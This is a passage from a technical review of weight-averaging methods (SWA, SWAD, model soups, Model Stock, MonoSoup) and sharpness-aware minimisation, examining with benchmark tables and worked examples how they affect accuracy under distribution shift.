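If each of $d$ weights varies independently around the minimum with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $d$ is in the millions, the run stays at a nearly constant distance from the minimum, almost always close to $\sigma\sqrt d$. For a ResNet-50 with 23 million weights and $\sigma=0.001$, that distance is about 4.8. The mean of $k$ independent checkpoints is only about $\sigma\sqrt{d/k}$ away, or 0.48 for 100 checkpoints. If the loss is quadratic around the minimum, the mean's excess loss is then 100 times smaller than a single checkpoint's. Consecutive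 checkpoints are strongly correlated, however, so averaging 100 in a row would help much less.

This calculation does not explain why averaging also beats a run whose learning rate falls to zero, since smaller steps reduce the scatter too. Averaging probably does better because training moves very slowly along flat directions. With a curvature of 0.4 and a learning rate of 0.001, each step covers only 0.04% of the remaining distance, so lowering the rate can leave the weight far from the centre. Izmailov and colleagues plotted the loss and found that ordinary training ended near the edge of a wide flat region, close to a steep rise, while the SWA solution lay further inside it.

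The averaged network often had a slightly higher training loss but a lower test error. This can happen when the loss valley is lopsided, as an example with one weight shows. Suppose the training loss is 0 at the minimum, and the curvature is 10 to the left and 0.4 to the right. The steep side pushes the weight back quickly and the gentle side slowly, so the run spends more time on the gentle side, and the average might end up 0.3 to the right of the minimum, where the training loss is 0.018. If new data move the valley by 0.5, left or right with equal probability, the expected loss is 0.65 at the old minimum and 0.16 at the average.

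Cha and colleagues drew similar plots for PACS, using the plane through three checkpoints from one run. On both the source domains and the unseen domain, the checkpoints lay at the edge of the low-loss region and their mean lay near its centre. The mean of three points is in the middle of their triangle by construction, but the lower loss there on the unseen domain is informative.

### How SWAD chooses what to average

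SWA had little effect in an early trial on PACS. *SelfReg* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2021) added it to a ResNet-18 trained with extra losses that pull together features of the same class. Mean accuracy rose from 83.05% to 83.30%, a gain smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

Cha and colleagues saw two obstacles to using SWA on DomainBed. Training is short (less than two epochs on DomainNet), so saving one checkpoint every few epochs leaves very few to average. Models also overfit the smaller datasets quickly. On PACS, ordinary training reached its best validation accuracy in under six epochs, or about 500 of its 5,000 iterations (weight updates). An average over the end of the run would therefore contain only overfitted weights.

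SWAD, short for stochastic weight averaging densely, therefore collects the weights at every iteration and uses the loss on held-out source pictures to decide when to start and stop. It keeps the learning rate constant and measures this validation loss every 100 iterations (every 50 on VLCS and every 500 on DomainNet). Three settings control the window:

- The optimum patience, $N_s=3$, sets the start. Averaging begins at the first check whose loss is the lowest of three consecutive checks, counting itself.
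- The overfitting patience, $N_e=6$, sets how long the loss must stay high before averaging ends.
- The tolerance, $r$, defines "high" as more than $r$ times the loss at the start of the window. It is 1.2 for VLCS and 1.3 for the other datasets.

Suppose the validation loss is 0.30 at iteration 400, after falling until then, and 0.33 and 0.31 at the next two checks. The window starts at iteration 400, and the limit is $1.3\times0.30=0.39$. If all six checks from iteration 2,000 to iteration 2,500 exceed 0.39, the window ends at iteration 2,000. If the loss never stays above the limit for that long, the window runs to the end of training. The final model is the plain mean over the window,

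$$\theta_{\mathrm{SWAD}}=\frac{1}{t_e-t_s+1}\sum_{i=t_s}^{t_e}\theta_i ,$$

which in this example covers 1,601 sets of weights. Cha and colleagues chose the three settings using source validation data, so the target played no part. They also froze the batch-normalisation records during training, which removes the need to recompute them.

Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Ensemble of Averages*, simplified this further. Their moving average starts at iteration $t_0=100$ and includes every later iteration:

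$$\hat\theta_t=\frac{t-t_0}{t-t_0+1}\,\hat\theta_{t-1}+\frac{1}{t-t_0+1}\,\theta_t .$$

This method has no averaging window to tune. It measures validation accuracy on the averaged network $\hat\theta_t$ and keeps the version that scores best on the source domains. The averaged network's accuracy on unseen domains fluctuates less during training than the unaveraged network's, which makes that choice more reliable. SWAD monitors the unaveraged network instead, and has to check the validation loss two to six times as often as usual.

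### Results on DomainBed

With a ResNet-50, SWAD averages 66.9% across five datasets and ERM averages 63.3%, but the ERM figure is the published DomainBed score and comes from a different experiment. When Cha and colleagues reran ERM, it scored 64.2%.

| Dataset | ERM, published | ERM, rerun | SWAD | Gain over rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5% | 84.2% | 88.1% | 3.9 |
| VLCS | 77.5% | 77.3% | 79.1% | 1.8 |
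| OfficeHome | 66.5% | 67.6% | 70.6% | 3.0 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1% | 47.8% | 50.0% | 2.2 |
| DomainNet | 40.9% | 44.0% | 46.5% | 2.5 |
| Average | 63.3% | 64.2% | 66.9% | 2.7 |

Most of the difference between the two ERM averages comes from DomainNet, where Cha and colleagues trained for 15,000 iterations instead of 5,000. The longer training raised ERM by 3.1 points on DomainNet, which adds 0.6 points to the average. SWAD also had the longer training, so its like-for-like gain is 2.7 points, not 3.6. That gain is still larger than the lead of any specialised algorithm in the original DomainBed comparison.

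The simpler moving average does almost as well. Arpit and colleagues obtained 66.5% with it, against 64.0% for their own ERM runs. The gain was larger for networks pretrained on far more images, at 3.9 points for a network pretrained on a billion and 5.0 points for a bigger one pretrained on 3.6 billion.

The average again hides differences between target domains. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists SWAD's PACS scores by domain. SWAD gains 4.6 points over published ERM results on art, 3.2 on sketches and 2.6 on cartoons, but only 0.1 on photographs, where ERM already scores 97.2%.

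On TerraIncognita, the gain depends heavily on whose ERM runs are used as the baseline. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports 49.0% for a new ERM run, 1.0 point below SWAD's published score. SWAD is ahead by 3.0 and 4.3 points at two camera locations and behind by 2.5 and 0.9 at the other two. The ERM scores have standard errors of one to two points, so noise could explain SWAD's losses and much of its lead. On OfficeHome, SWAD beats the new ERM run in all four domains, by 2.4 to 5.8 points.

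### Which parts of SWAD matter

Cha and colleagues tested variants of SWAD on PACS and VLCS, holding out an extra fifth of the source data for testing. The full method averaged 83.0% on unseen domains. Taking a checkpoint every 100 iterations instead of every iteration lowered this to 82.2%, and replacing the adaptive window with the last 1,000 iterations lowered it to 81.7%. Keeping the adaptive start but averaging to the end of training gave 82.4%.

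The window matters mainly on VLCS, where fixing it lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, compared with 0.5 on PACS. The evidence for dense sampling is weaker. With the fixed window, sampling every iteration instead of every 100 improved the average by only 0.1 points. With the adaptive window, it added 0.8 points, but the sparse version's standard errors were 0.4 on PACS and 0.7 on VLCS, from three runs each. Arpit and colleagues found that the sampling interval made little difference unless it was very long, which fits the earlier point that neighbouring iterations are nearly copies of each other. Dense sampling may still help when overfitting makes the window so short that sparse sampling would include only a few checkpoints.

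Arpit and colleagues also found that averaging worked best when it started close to the pretrained weights. The start may therefore not need careful timing when the average covers a long stretch of training and validation uses the averaged network.

### ImageNet without domain labels

Cha and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has no domain labels, and tested it on altered or unusual pictures. They averaged the weights from every iteration in the last 20% of the 90 training epochs, so this experiment does not test the adaptive window.

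| Test | ERM | SWA | SWAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary test pictures | 76.5% | 76.9% | 77.0% |
| ImageNet-R: art, cartoons, toys, sculptures | 36.7% | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| Background challenge: objects on changed backgrounds | 8.7% | 10.9% | 11.8% |
| ImageNet-C: noise, blur, weather (error score, lower is better) | 57.6 | 56.8 | 55.7 |

SWAD therefore does not need several distinct source domains to improve accuracy under a shift. Its gain of 2.1 points on ImageNet-R is four times its gain on ordinary test images, but ERM also makes many more errors on ImageNet-R. SWAD removed about 3% of ERM's errors on ImageNet-R and 2% on ordinary images, so the gains are much closer when measured as a share of errors.

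### Source accuracy and target accuracy

Averaging might help on unseen domains only because it improves the classifier in general. To test this, Cha and colleagues compared SWAD on PACS with other methods that improve ordinary test accuracy. Mixup trains on blends of two pictures, and CutMix pastes a patch of one picture into another. VAT and the Π-model penalise predictions that change when the picture changes slightly. An exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights gives recent ones more influence.

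| Method | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96.6% | 85.3% |
| Mixup | 97.3% | 84.8% |
| CutMix | 97.6% | 83.8% |
| VAT | 96.9% | 85.4% |
| Π-model | 96.8% | 83.5% |
| EMA | 97.0% | 85.5% |
| SWA | 97.1% | 85.9% |
| SWAD | 97.7% | 87.1% |

Every method raised source accuracy, but only SWA and SWAD significantly raised target accuracy. CutMix and SWAD have almost the same source accuracy, but SWAD's target accuracy is 3.3 points higher, so better source accuracy is not enough to produce SWAD's gain.

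Cha and colleagues attribute the difference to flatness, but the comparison does not establish this, because they did not measure the flatness of the Mixup and CutMix networks. SWAD also differs from those methods in that it cancels noise in the weights and avoids the need to pick a single checkpoint. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which seeks flatness without averaging, gained an insignificant 0.2 points on the target in the same experiment. Averaging alone is not sufficient either, since EMA also gained only 0.2 points. However, with the decay of 0.99 used here, EMA mostly covers the last 100 iterations, which are probably too few for the weights to move far along flat directions.

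Averaging also helps on domains seen in training, so the PACS comparison does not show that it specifically helps with new domains. Arpit and colleagues pooled all the domains of a dataset and tested on held-out pictures from the same pool. Their moving average raised accuracy from 94.4% to 96.8% on PACS and from 77.1% to 83.6% on OfficeHome. The 6.5-point gain on OfficeHome is larger than the 4.0 points the same method gained on unseen OfficeHome domains. Much of the benefit seems to come from reducing the effect of noise in the training run, whichever domain the test pictures come from.

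### Uses in 2026

SWAD still serves as a baseline for new methods. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes an approximation of it that averages sparsely saved checkpoints. The paper's own method picks a single checkpoint instead of averaging. From the checkpoints whose source accuracy is within 0.5 points of the best, it chooses the one with the most reliable probabilities on held-out source pictures. Over 360 runs on OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, this improved calibration on the target, meaning that the network's confidence more closely matched how often it was right. Mean target accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, and the confidence interval included zero.

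Averaging has had mixed results in out-of-distribution detection, where a network must flag pictures that belong to none of its classes. Shinohara and Aizawa (2026), in *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested an average of checkpoints with learned coefficients. They measured how often the network was less confident about an unfamiliar picture than about a familiar one. Compared with further ordinary training, the learned average raised this score from 77.0% to 78.7% when the unfamiliar pictures were house numbers, but lowered it from 73.2% to 70.2% when they were textures. Better classification on a new domain therefore does not necessarily bring better recognition of unfamiliar classes.

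*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that SWA models lose less accuracy than single checkpoints under distribution shift, and attributes this to flatter minima. It also points out that averaging along a run requires the intermediate checkpoints, which developers usually don't release alongside the final weights.

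## Model soups: averaging separately fine-tuned models

SWAD averages weights from a single training run, but developers often fine-tune a pretrained network many times, with dozens of different settings, then keep the model with the best validation accuracy and discard the rest. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) instead averaged the final weights of such runs and called the result a model soup. A soup needs no training beyond the original fine-tuning runs.

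### Uniform and greedy soups

Suppose a search produces $k$ models with weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$, all fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. The uniform soup is their mean:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{soup}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i .$$

A few badly trained models can spoil this mean. The greedy soup uses a validation set to keep them out:

1. Sort the models from highest to lowest validation accuracy.
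2. Start the soup with the best model.
3. Take the next model and average its weights with those of the models already in the soup.
4. Keep the model if the new average does at least as well on the validation set as the old one. Otherwise drop it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every remaining model.

For example, three models might have validation accuracies of 80%, 79% and 74%. If averaging the weights of the first two gives a model that scores 81%, the greedy soup keeps the 79% model. If adding the 74% model then lowers the score to 80.5%, the soup leaves it out. The greedy soup can't do worse than the best single model on the validation set, but it can on a new domain, because the validation images come from the source domain.

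### Results on ImageNet and five shifted test sets

The main experiment used CLIP, a network that OpenAI pretrained to match images with their captions. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT-B/32 version on ImageNet 72 times, each time randomly choosing the learning rate, number of epochs, data augmentation and other settings. They held out about 2% of the training images for validation.

They then tested the models on ImageNet and on five other datasets with ImageNet classes. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected by the original procedure. ImageNet-R contains art and cartoons, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches. ObjectNet shows objects at unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that are especially hard to classify.

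| Model | ImageNet | Mean of the five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Second-best single model | 79.89% | 43.87% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90% | 49.44% |
| Ensemble of all the models | 81.19% | 50.77% |

Compared with the best single model, the uniform soup gained the most under shift, 3.6 points, but lost 0.4 points on ImageNet. The greedy soup, which kept only five models, gained 2.9 points under shift and 0.7 on ImageNet. Greedy selection produced the same trade-off in ensembles, raising ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points and lowering accuracy under shift by 1.3. Selecting models by their effect on ImageNet accuracy therefore reduced accuracy under shift compared with using all of them.

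Some of the gain under shift comes from avoiding an unlucky choice of model. The two best models on ImageNet are half a point apart there but 4 points apart on the shifted sets, so ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to which model will transfer. Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026), in *Model soups need only one ingredient*, examined 70 of these models and found one that scored 50.67% under shift, almost the same as the greedy soup. It scored only 78.11% on ImageNet, so the usual selection rule would have rejected it, whereas the soup reaches similar accuracy under shift without using any shifted data.

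Extra training time does not explain the gain. In a smaller test, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned three models with weak, medium and strong augmentation, which scored between 43.2% and 43.8% under distribution shift. The soup of all three scored 48.0%. A single model trained for three times as long, with a random mix of the three augmentation levels, scored 42.2%.

Soups also helped when each model was already an average of weights from its own training run, so the two kinds of averaging are not interchangeable. Combining soups with SAM worked less well. Fine-tuning with SAM raised ImageNet accuracy from about 79.2% to 79.6% but lowered accuracy under distribution shift from 45.1% to 43.8%. Averaging two SAM models raised accuracy under shift by 0.7 points, compared with 1.3 points for two models fine-tuned without SAM. This is weak evidence because there were only two runs of each kind,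 but it does not suggest that seeking flat minima can replace averaging.

The gains are smaller for a stronger network. Wortsman and colleagues produced 58 fine-tuned versions of ViT-G, a much larger vision network pretrained on about three billion images. The greedy soup included 14 of them and scored 90.94% on ImageNet, against 90.72% for the model with the best validation accuracy. Under distribution shift it scored 85.02% against 84.38%, which removes about 4% of the remaining errors. The improvement was statistically significant on every test set except ObjectNet. The greedy ensemble matched the soup on ImageNet but scored 84.33% under shift, slightly below the single model.

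Model soups did not improve calibration, whereas ensembles did. Averaging also helped less for a network pretrained on ImageNet-22k, which is smaller and less varied than CLIP's pretraining data.

A soup of only a few models can do worse under distribution shift than the network did before fine-tuning. In *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging*, Buades and Lisani (2026) used the pretrained CLIP network and two versions fine-tuned on ImageNet. Across ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the pretrained network had an average accuracy of 47.2%, and the better fine-tuned version had 41.9%. Averaging the weights of the two fine-tuned versions gave 43.6%, recovering about a third of the accuracy the better one had lost.

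Model Stock, an earlier merging rule, reached 48.9% with the same two fine-tuned models. It averages their updates (the fine-tuned weights minus the pretrained weights) and then shrinks the result in each layer by a factor of

$$\lambda=\frac{2\cos\varphi}{1+\cos\varphi},$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two updates. If they point in the same direction, Model Stock keeps the whole average. At 60 degrees it keeps two thirds, and at 90 degrees it returns the layer to its pretrained weights. Its advantage over the plain soup therefore comes from interpolation with the pretrained model.

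### When weights can be averaged

Averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a useless one. For example, a network with two hidden units that outputs $\max(0,u_1x)+\max(0,u_2x)$ computes $|x|$ when $(u_1,u_2)=(1,-1)$, and also when the units are swapped to give $(-1,1)$. The mean of these weights is $(0,0)$, and that network outputs 0 for every input. Networks trained from different random starts can hold similar features in different units, so averaging their weights mixes unrelated features.

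Averaging works when the two models have linear mode connectivity, meaning that the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights. Fuller, Green and Shelhamer (2026), in *Self-Soupervision*, state the condition in terms of accuracy. For every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$\mathrm{acc}\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B\big)\ \ge\ (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{acc}(\theta_A)+\lambda\,\mathrm{acc}(\theta_B).$$

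If two models score 80% and 76%, connectivity requires the model made by averaging their weights equally to score at least 78%. An averaged model that scores 79% meets this condition but is still worse than the better original, so connectivity makes a soup possible but doesn't guarantee that it helps.

Connectivity also depends on the test data, so two models could be connected on photographs but separated by a ridge of high loss on sketches. Wortsman and colleagues checked this for CLIP by plotting the error on the plane through the pretrained weights and two fine-tuned models. On both ImageNet and the shifted sets, the error formed a single basin whose lowest point lay away from all three models.

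#### A shared pretrained start

Wortsman and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which Frankle and colleagues tested how much training two models must share for weight averaging to work. When two ImageNet networks started from the same random weights but processed the data in different orders, averaging their weights produced a network that did no better than random guessing. When the two runs shared the first part of training, averaging did not reduce accuracy. Models fine-tuned from one pretrained network fit this pattern, since they share a long period of pretraining.

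Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*, tested averaging models fine-tuned from different pretrained networks. They pretrained ten networks separately and fine-tuned each in 24 ways on CIFAR-100. On average, the fine-tuned models lay about 325 units from their own pretrained network, while the pretrained networks lay about 2,750 units from one another. Averages across the ten families never exceeded 1% accuracy, the level of random guessing among 100 classes, even after Falk and colleagues applied Git Re-Basin, which reorders hidden units so that networks match. They suggest that the algorithm may work poorly on transformers, or that averaging several models at once is harder than averaging two.

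Ensembles average models' predictions, not their weights, so the models don't need a shared starting point. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) ensembled language models trained from different random starting weights. For a fixed amount of training text, an ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models reached a lower loss than the projected limit for a single model of any size.

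#### Moderate learning rates

Averaging can fail even when models share a starting point, if fine-tuning moves the weights too far. In the CLIP experiments, models trained with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ often had a ridge of high error between them, and the greedy recipe usually excluded them. At very low rates, the models barely differed, so soups and ensembles performed about equally, but neither did especially well. Both did best at rates in between.

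A uniform soup can fail badly on text classification. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether sentences are grammatical, using 32 runs with learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$. The best model scored 59.1 on a scale where 0 means chance, and the uniform soup scored 0.0. The greedy soup avoided this failure but, at 59.1, did not improve on the best model.

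Ramé and colleagues measured similar failures under a change of domain, using the art domain of OfficeHome as the target. They compared weight averages and ensembles of 20 models while varying how the classifier (the final layer) was initialised and the range of training settings.

| Classifier start | Training settings | Weight average | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Mild | 67.3% | 66.1% |
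| Different | Mild | 65.0% | 67.5% |
| Shared | Extreme | 56.6% | 64.3% |

Giving each model its own random classifier lowered the weight average's accuracy by 2.3 points, even though the rest of each network started from the same pretrained weights. The same change raised the ensemble's accuracy by 1.4 points, because more varied models make more varied mistakes. Extreme settings, with learning rates up to about six times the maximum used in the mild settings, lowered the ensemble's accuracy by 1.8 points because they made the individual models worse. The weight average fell by 10.7 points, well below the 62.9% that a single ordinary model reached. Most of that fall must therefore come from combining incompatible weights.

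The large collection of vision transformers gave mixed results as well. When Falk and colleagues averaged models that differed only in their random seed, accuracy sometimes rose. Averaging models that differed in any other setting, such as the learning rate or the optimiser, almost always lowered it. Their learning rates ran from $10^{-4}$ to $3\times10^{-3}$, and CLIP soups had trouble even at the lowest of these. The safe range differs between networks and optimisers, but the result fits the other evidence. Falk and colleagues did not test these soups under distribution shift.

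#### How different the models should be

Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging two models helped more when the angle between their updates was closer to 90 degrees. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues seem to have found the opposite when they used Model Stock to merge all 2,415 pairs of the 70 CLIP models. Many merged models were worse than the better model in the pair, both on ImageNet and under distribution shift, and the pairs that improved on both had well-aligned updates.

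Wortsman and colleagues compared each soup with the mean accuracy of its two ingredients and left out learning rates of $10^{-4}$ or more, whereas Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared each merged model with its better ingredient and included all the settings. If models scoring 80% and 70% merge into one that scores 78%, the merged model is 3 points above their mean but 2 points below the better one. Unlike a plain average, Model Stock also shrinks poorly aligned updates.

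Differences between models seem to help as long as the models stay connected. Ramé and colleagues found the same trade-off when they averaged pairs of models trained with different learning rates. A wider gap between the rates made the models' predictions more diverse, but when the gap was too wide, the weight average performed worse than the ensemble.

### Why a soup can beat an ensemble

If a network's outputs changed linearly with its weights, a soup and an ensemble would give identical predictions. Wortsman and colleagues derived an approximation for how far real networks depart from this. Take two models with weights $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$. The soup has weights $(1-\alpha)\theta_0+\alpha\theta_1$, and the ensemble averages the models' logits (their class scores before conversion to probabilities) in the same proportions. The difference in loss is roughly

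$$\mathcal L^{\mathrm{soup}}_\alpha-\mathcal L^{\mathrm{ens}}_\alpha\approx\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\left(-\frac{d^2\mathcal L^{\mathrm{soup}}_\alpha}{d\alpha^2}+\beta^2\,\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{Y\sim p}\big[\Delta f_Y(x)\big]\right).$$

A negative value means the soup has the lower loss. Here $p$ denotes the soup's predicted probabilities for picture $x$, and $\Delta f_Y(x)$ is the difference between the two models' logits for class $Y$. The constant $\beta$ rescales the logits so that the soup's confidence matches its accuracy.

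The second derivative measures how the loss curves along the line between the two models. If the loss is convex there, this term favours the soup. The variance measures how much the two models disagree. It is never negative, so it favours the ensemble, but it is small when the models nearly agree or when the soup is confident.

For example, suppose there are two classes, "dog" and "horse", and one model's logit is 1 higher for "dog" and 1 lower for "horse" than the other's. If the soup gives "dog" a probability of 99%, the variance is $0.99\times0.01\times2^2\approx0.04$. If it gives 50%, the variance is 1. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, $\beta=1$ and a second derivative of 0.5, the soup's loss is about 0.06 lower than the ensemble's in the confident case and 0.06 higher in the uncertain one.

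A convex loss is therefore not enough for the soup to outperform the ensemble. When the logits are exactly linear along the line between the two models, the loss is still convex, but its second derivative equals the disagreement term, so the two cancel. The soup does better only if the second derivative is larger than the disagreement term.

The curvature in this formula is the second derivative $\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian and $\delta=\theta_1-\theta_0$. It covers only one direction out of millions, so the soup could still be in a very sharp minimum in every other direction. It also grows with the squared distance between the models. More curvature along the line between them favours the soup, which is the reverse of the usual argument for flat minima. If the loss along that line is a symmetric parabola with a second derivative of 0.8, both models lie 0.1 above the midpoint.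 With a second derivative of 8, they lie 1.0 above it, so averaging improves on them by more.

Wortsman and colleagues tested the approximation on 21 pairs of CLIP checkpoints, using ImageNet and the five shifted sets. When they excluded models trained at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, its predictions correlated strongly with the true differences in both loss and error. But they tuned $\beta$ on each test set, and with $\beta=1$ the formula predicted differences in error far less well. Tuning $\beta$ and calculating the loss curvature both require labelled test images, so researchers can use the formula to help explain a result, but not to predict whether a soup will suit an unseen domain.

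The approximation also doesn't explain why, for random pairs from the 72 CLIP models, ensembles were usually slightly better on ImageNet but soups were usually better under shift. Networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar pictures, which by itself would increase the variance and favour the ensemble. Either the curvature along the line grows even more than the variance under shift, or the approximation misses something.

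### Soups from one run and soups without labels

Training dozens of models is expensive, so Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues looked for a substitute that needs only one. Their method, MonoSoup, applies singular value decomposition to each layer's update, which splits it into directions ordered by strength. It then multiplies the weak directions by $\lambda_{\mathrm{weak}}$ and the strong ones by $\lambda_{\mathrm{strong}}$:

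$$\lambda_{\mathrm{weak}}=\rho+(1-\rho)\,c,\qquad \lambda_{\mathrm{strong}}=1-\lambda_{\mathrm{weak}} .$$

The number $\rho$ is the squared ratio of the largest singular value among the weak directions to the largest overall. The number $c$ is the square root of the weak directions' share of the update's squared size. If $\rho=0.04$ and the weak directions account for 9% of the squared size, then $c=0.3$, and MonoSoup keeps about 33% of the weak directions and 67% of the strong ones.

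MonoSoup modifies a single fine-tuned model rather than averaging several. Both multipliers lie between 0 and 1, so it always shrinks the fine-tuning update, moving the network back towards its pretrained weights by different amounts in different directions. For the CLIP model with the best ImageNet accuracy, MonoSoup raised accuracy under distribution shift from 47.96% to 48.94% and left ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged. For the model with the worst accuracy under shift, it raised that accuracy from 36.71% to 42.78%, which is still below the 46.2% the network scored before fine-tuning.

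The uniform soup of the same collection had 51.4% accuracy under distribution shift. MonoSoup came close only when it started from the model with the best accuracy under shift, which it raised from 50.67% to 50.91%. A variant with a fixed threshold between strong and weak directions reached 51.60%. Choosing that starting model requires shifted test data, so these figures are not evidence that one ordinary fine-tuning run can replace a soup.

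Other work varies the data or the training objective as well as the settings. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP separately on six datasets, including food, cars and textures, and averaged the resulting weights with the pretrained ones. The soup was 6.4 points more accurate than CLIP on CIFAR-100, although none of the fine-tuning used that dataset. The result depended substantially on which models were included in the average.

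Fuller and colleagues started with a network pretrained to reconstruct hidden parts of images and trained four copies further, each with a different label-free method. They then fine-tuned each copy on labelled ImageNet images at four learning rates. The resulting models could be averaged, which adds to the known cases of linear mode connectivity.

On the corrupted pictures of ImageNet-C, the uniform soup scored 32.3%, against 28.6% for its best single ingredient and 30.9% for a soup without the label-free stage. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, it scored 0.1 points below its best ingredient. As in the CLIP experiment, uniform averaging helped under shift and slightly hurt source accuracy. The soup's advantage over an ensemble of the same models was less consistent, as it scored 0.9 points higher on ImageNet-C but 0.7 points lower on the art and cartoons of ImageNet-R.

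Unlabelled pictures of the target domain produced much larger gains. Fuller and colleagues used corrupted pictures for the label-free stage and tested on different pictures with the same corruptions. Accuracy rose to 35.7% on ImageNet-C and from 22.9% to 29.5% on LAION-C, another set of corruptions. These results do not apply to a domain that is unavailable until testing.

### Language models

Wortsman and colleagues also tested soups of text classifiers on data from the same distribution as the training data. The greedy soup beat the best single model in 10 of 20 combinations of model and task, and the gains were smaller than for images.

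Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested merging on language models under a loose form of distribution shift. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, in three ways on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. They treated GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as in-distribution and used three shifted tests: GSM-Plus, which alters GSM8K problems; GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of the GSM8K test set; and the harder mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro. They acknowledge that this division is less strict than in vision, and GSM8K-Platinum is hardly a new domain.

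Merging two of the fine-tuned models with Model Stock raised accuracy on these tests by 0.4 to 1.4 points over the better of the two. MonoSoup gained 0.7 to 1.9 points over ordinary fine-tuning. The 9.2-point gains that the paper reports on two of the tests are relative to the model before fine-tuning. On GSM-Plus, for instance, one ordinary fine-tuning run raised accuracy from 22.5% to 30.8%, and MonoSoup brought it to 31.9%. Both methods also pull the weights back towards their pretrained values, so these tests cannot show how much averaging alone would help a language model on unfamiliar problems.

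## Whether flatness predicts accuracy on unseen domains

Averaging both flattens the solution and cancels noise in the weights, so either or both effects could explain the gains from SWAD and soups. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a cleaner test of flatness because it involves no averaging. If flatness causes the gains on unseen domains, SAM should help about as much as an equally flat average.

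### How SAM works

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced SAM to improve accuracy on ordinary test data. Its objective is the robust loss with radius $\rho$. Finding the worst point within that radius at every step would take far too long, so SAM estimates it from the slope. Each update has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss at the current weights $w$, using one batch of training images.
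2. Move uphill by a distance $\rho$, to $\hat w=w+\rho\,g/\|g\|$.
3. Compute the gradient again at $\hat w$.
4. Go back to $w$ and take an ordinary downhill step with the gradient from $\hat w$, so that $w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L(\hat w)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

Each SAM update needs two gradients instead of one, which roughly doubles the training computation. *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Schapiro and Zhao, 2024) describes the two approximations SAM makes. SAM treats the loss as linear within the radius $\rho$, which becomes less accurate as $\rho$ grows. It also ignores how the uphill move depends on $w$, and so drops a term that contains second derivatives.

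The small ReLU network from the discussion of rescaling shows how these steps can lead to flatter minima. Its minima lie along the curve $w_1w_2=1$, which includes the sharp minimum at $(10,0.1)$ and the much flatter one at $(1,1)$. The table gives the gradients at two points on either side of the sharp minimum, with $\rho=0.5$.

| Current weights | Ordinary gradient | SAM gradient |
|---|---|---|
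| $(10,\ 0.101)$ | $(0.001,\ 0.1)$ | $(3.0,\ 50.2)$ |
| $(10,\ 0.099)$ | $(-0.001,\ -0.1)$ | $(2.0,\ -50.1)$ |

The two ordinary gradients cancel, so ordinary training stays near $(10,0.1)$. The SAM gradients nearly cancel for $w_2$, but both are positive for $w_1$. With a small learning rate, SAM therefore keeps lowering $w_1$, and the network moves along the valley towards the flatter solution.

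Experiments by Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams showed that SAM does not always reach a flat solution. Schliserman and colleagues also prove that SAM can minimise the training loss but converge to a minimum that is not flat. Low accuracy for SAM on unseen domains is therefore evidence against the benefit of flatness only if SAM did flatten the solution.

### SAM on unseen domains

Cha and colleagues ran SAM on the five DomainBed datasets, both alone and combined with SWAD.

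| Dataset | ERM, rerun | SAM | SWAD | SAM with SWAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.2% | 85.8% | 88.1% | 87.1% |
| VLCS | 77.3% | 79.4% | 79.1% | 78.5% |
| OfficeHome | 67.6% | 69.6% | 70.6% | 69.9% |
| TerraIncognita | 47.8% | 43.3% | 50.0% | 45.3% |
| DomainNet | 44.0% | 44.3% | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| Average | 64.2% | 64.5% | 66.9% | 65.5% |

SAM's average accuracy is 1.2 points above the published ERM score of 63.3%, and Cha and colleagues cite this as support for seeking flat minima. SAM beats their own ERM runs by only 0.3 points, mainly because it scores 4.5 points below ERM on TerraIncognita, the wildlife camera dataset. On the other four datasets it gains 1.5 points on average, about half the 2.8 points gained by weight averaging with SWAD.

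Adding SAM to SWAD lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points. Cha and colleagues used default settings for the combination, which may have put it at a disadvantage. But they also used default settings for CORAL with SWAD, which reached 67.3%, slightly better than SWAD alone. They suspect that SAM keeps the weights too similar during a training run for averaging to help much.

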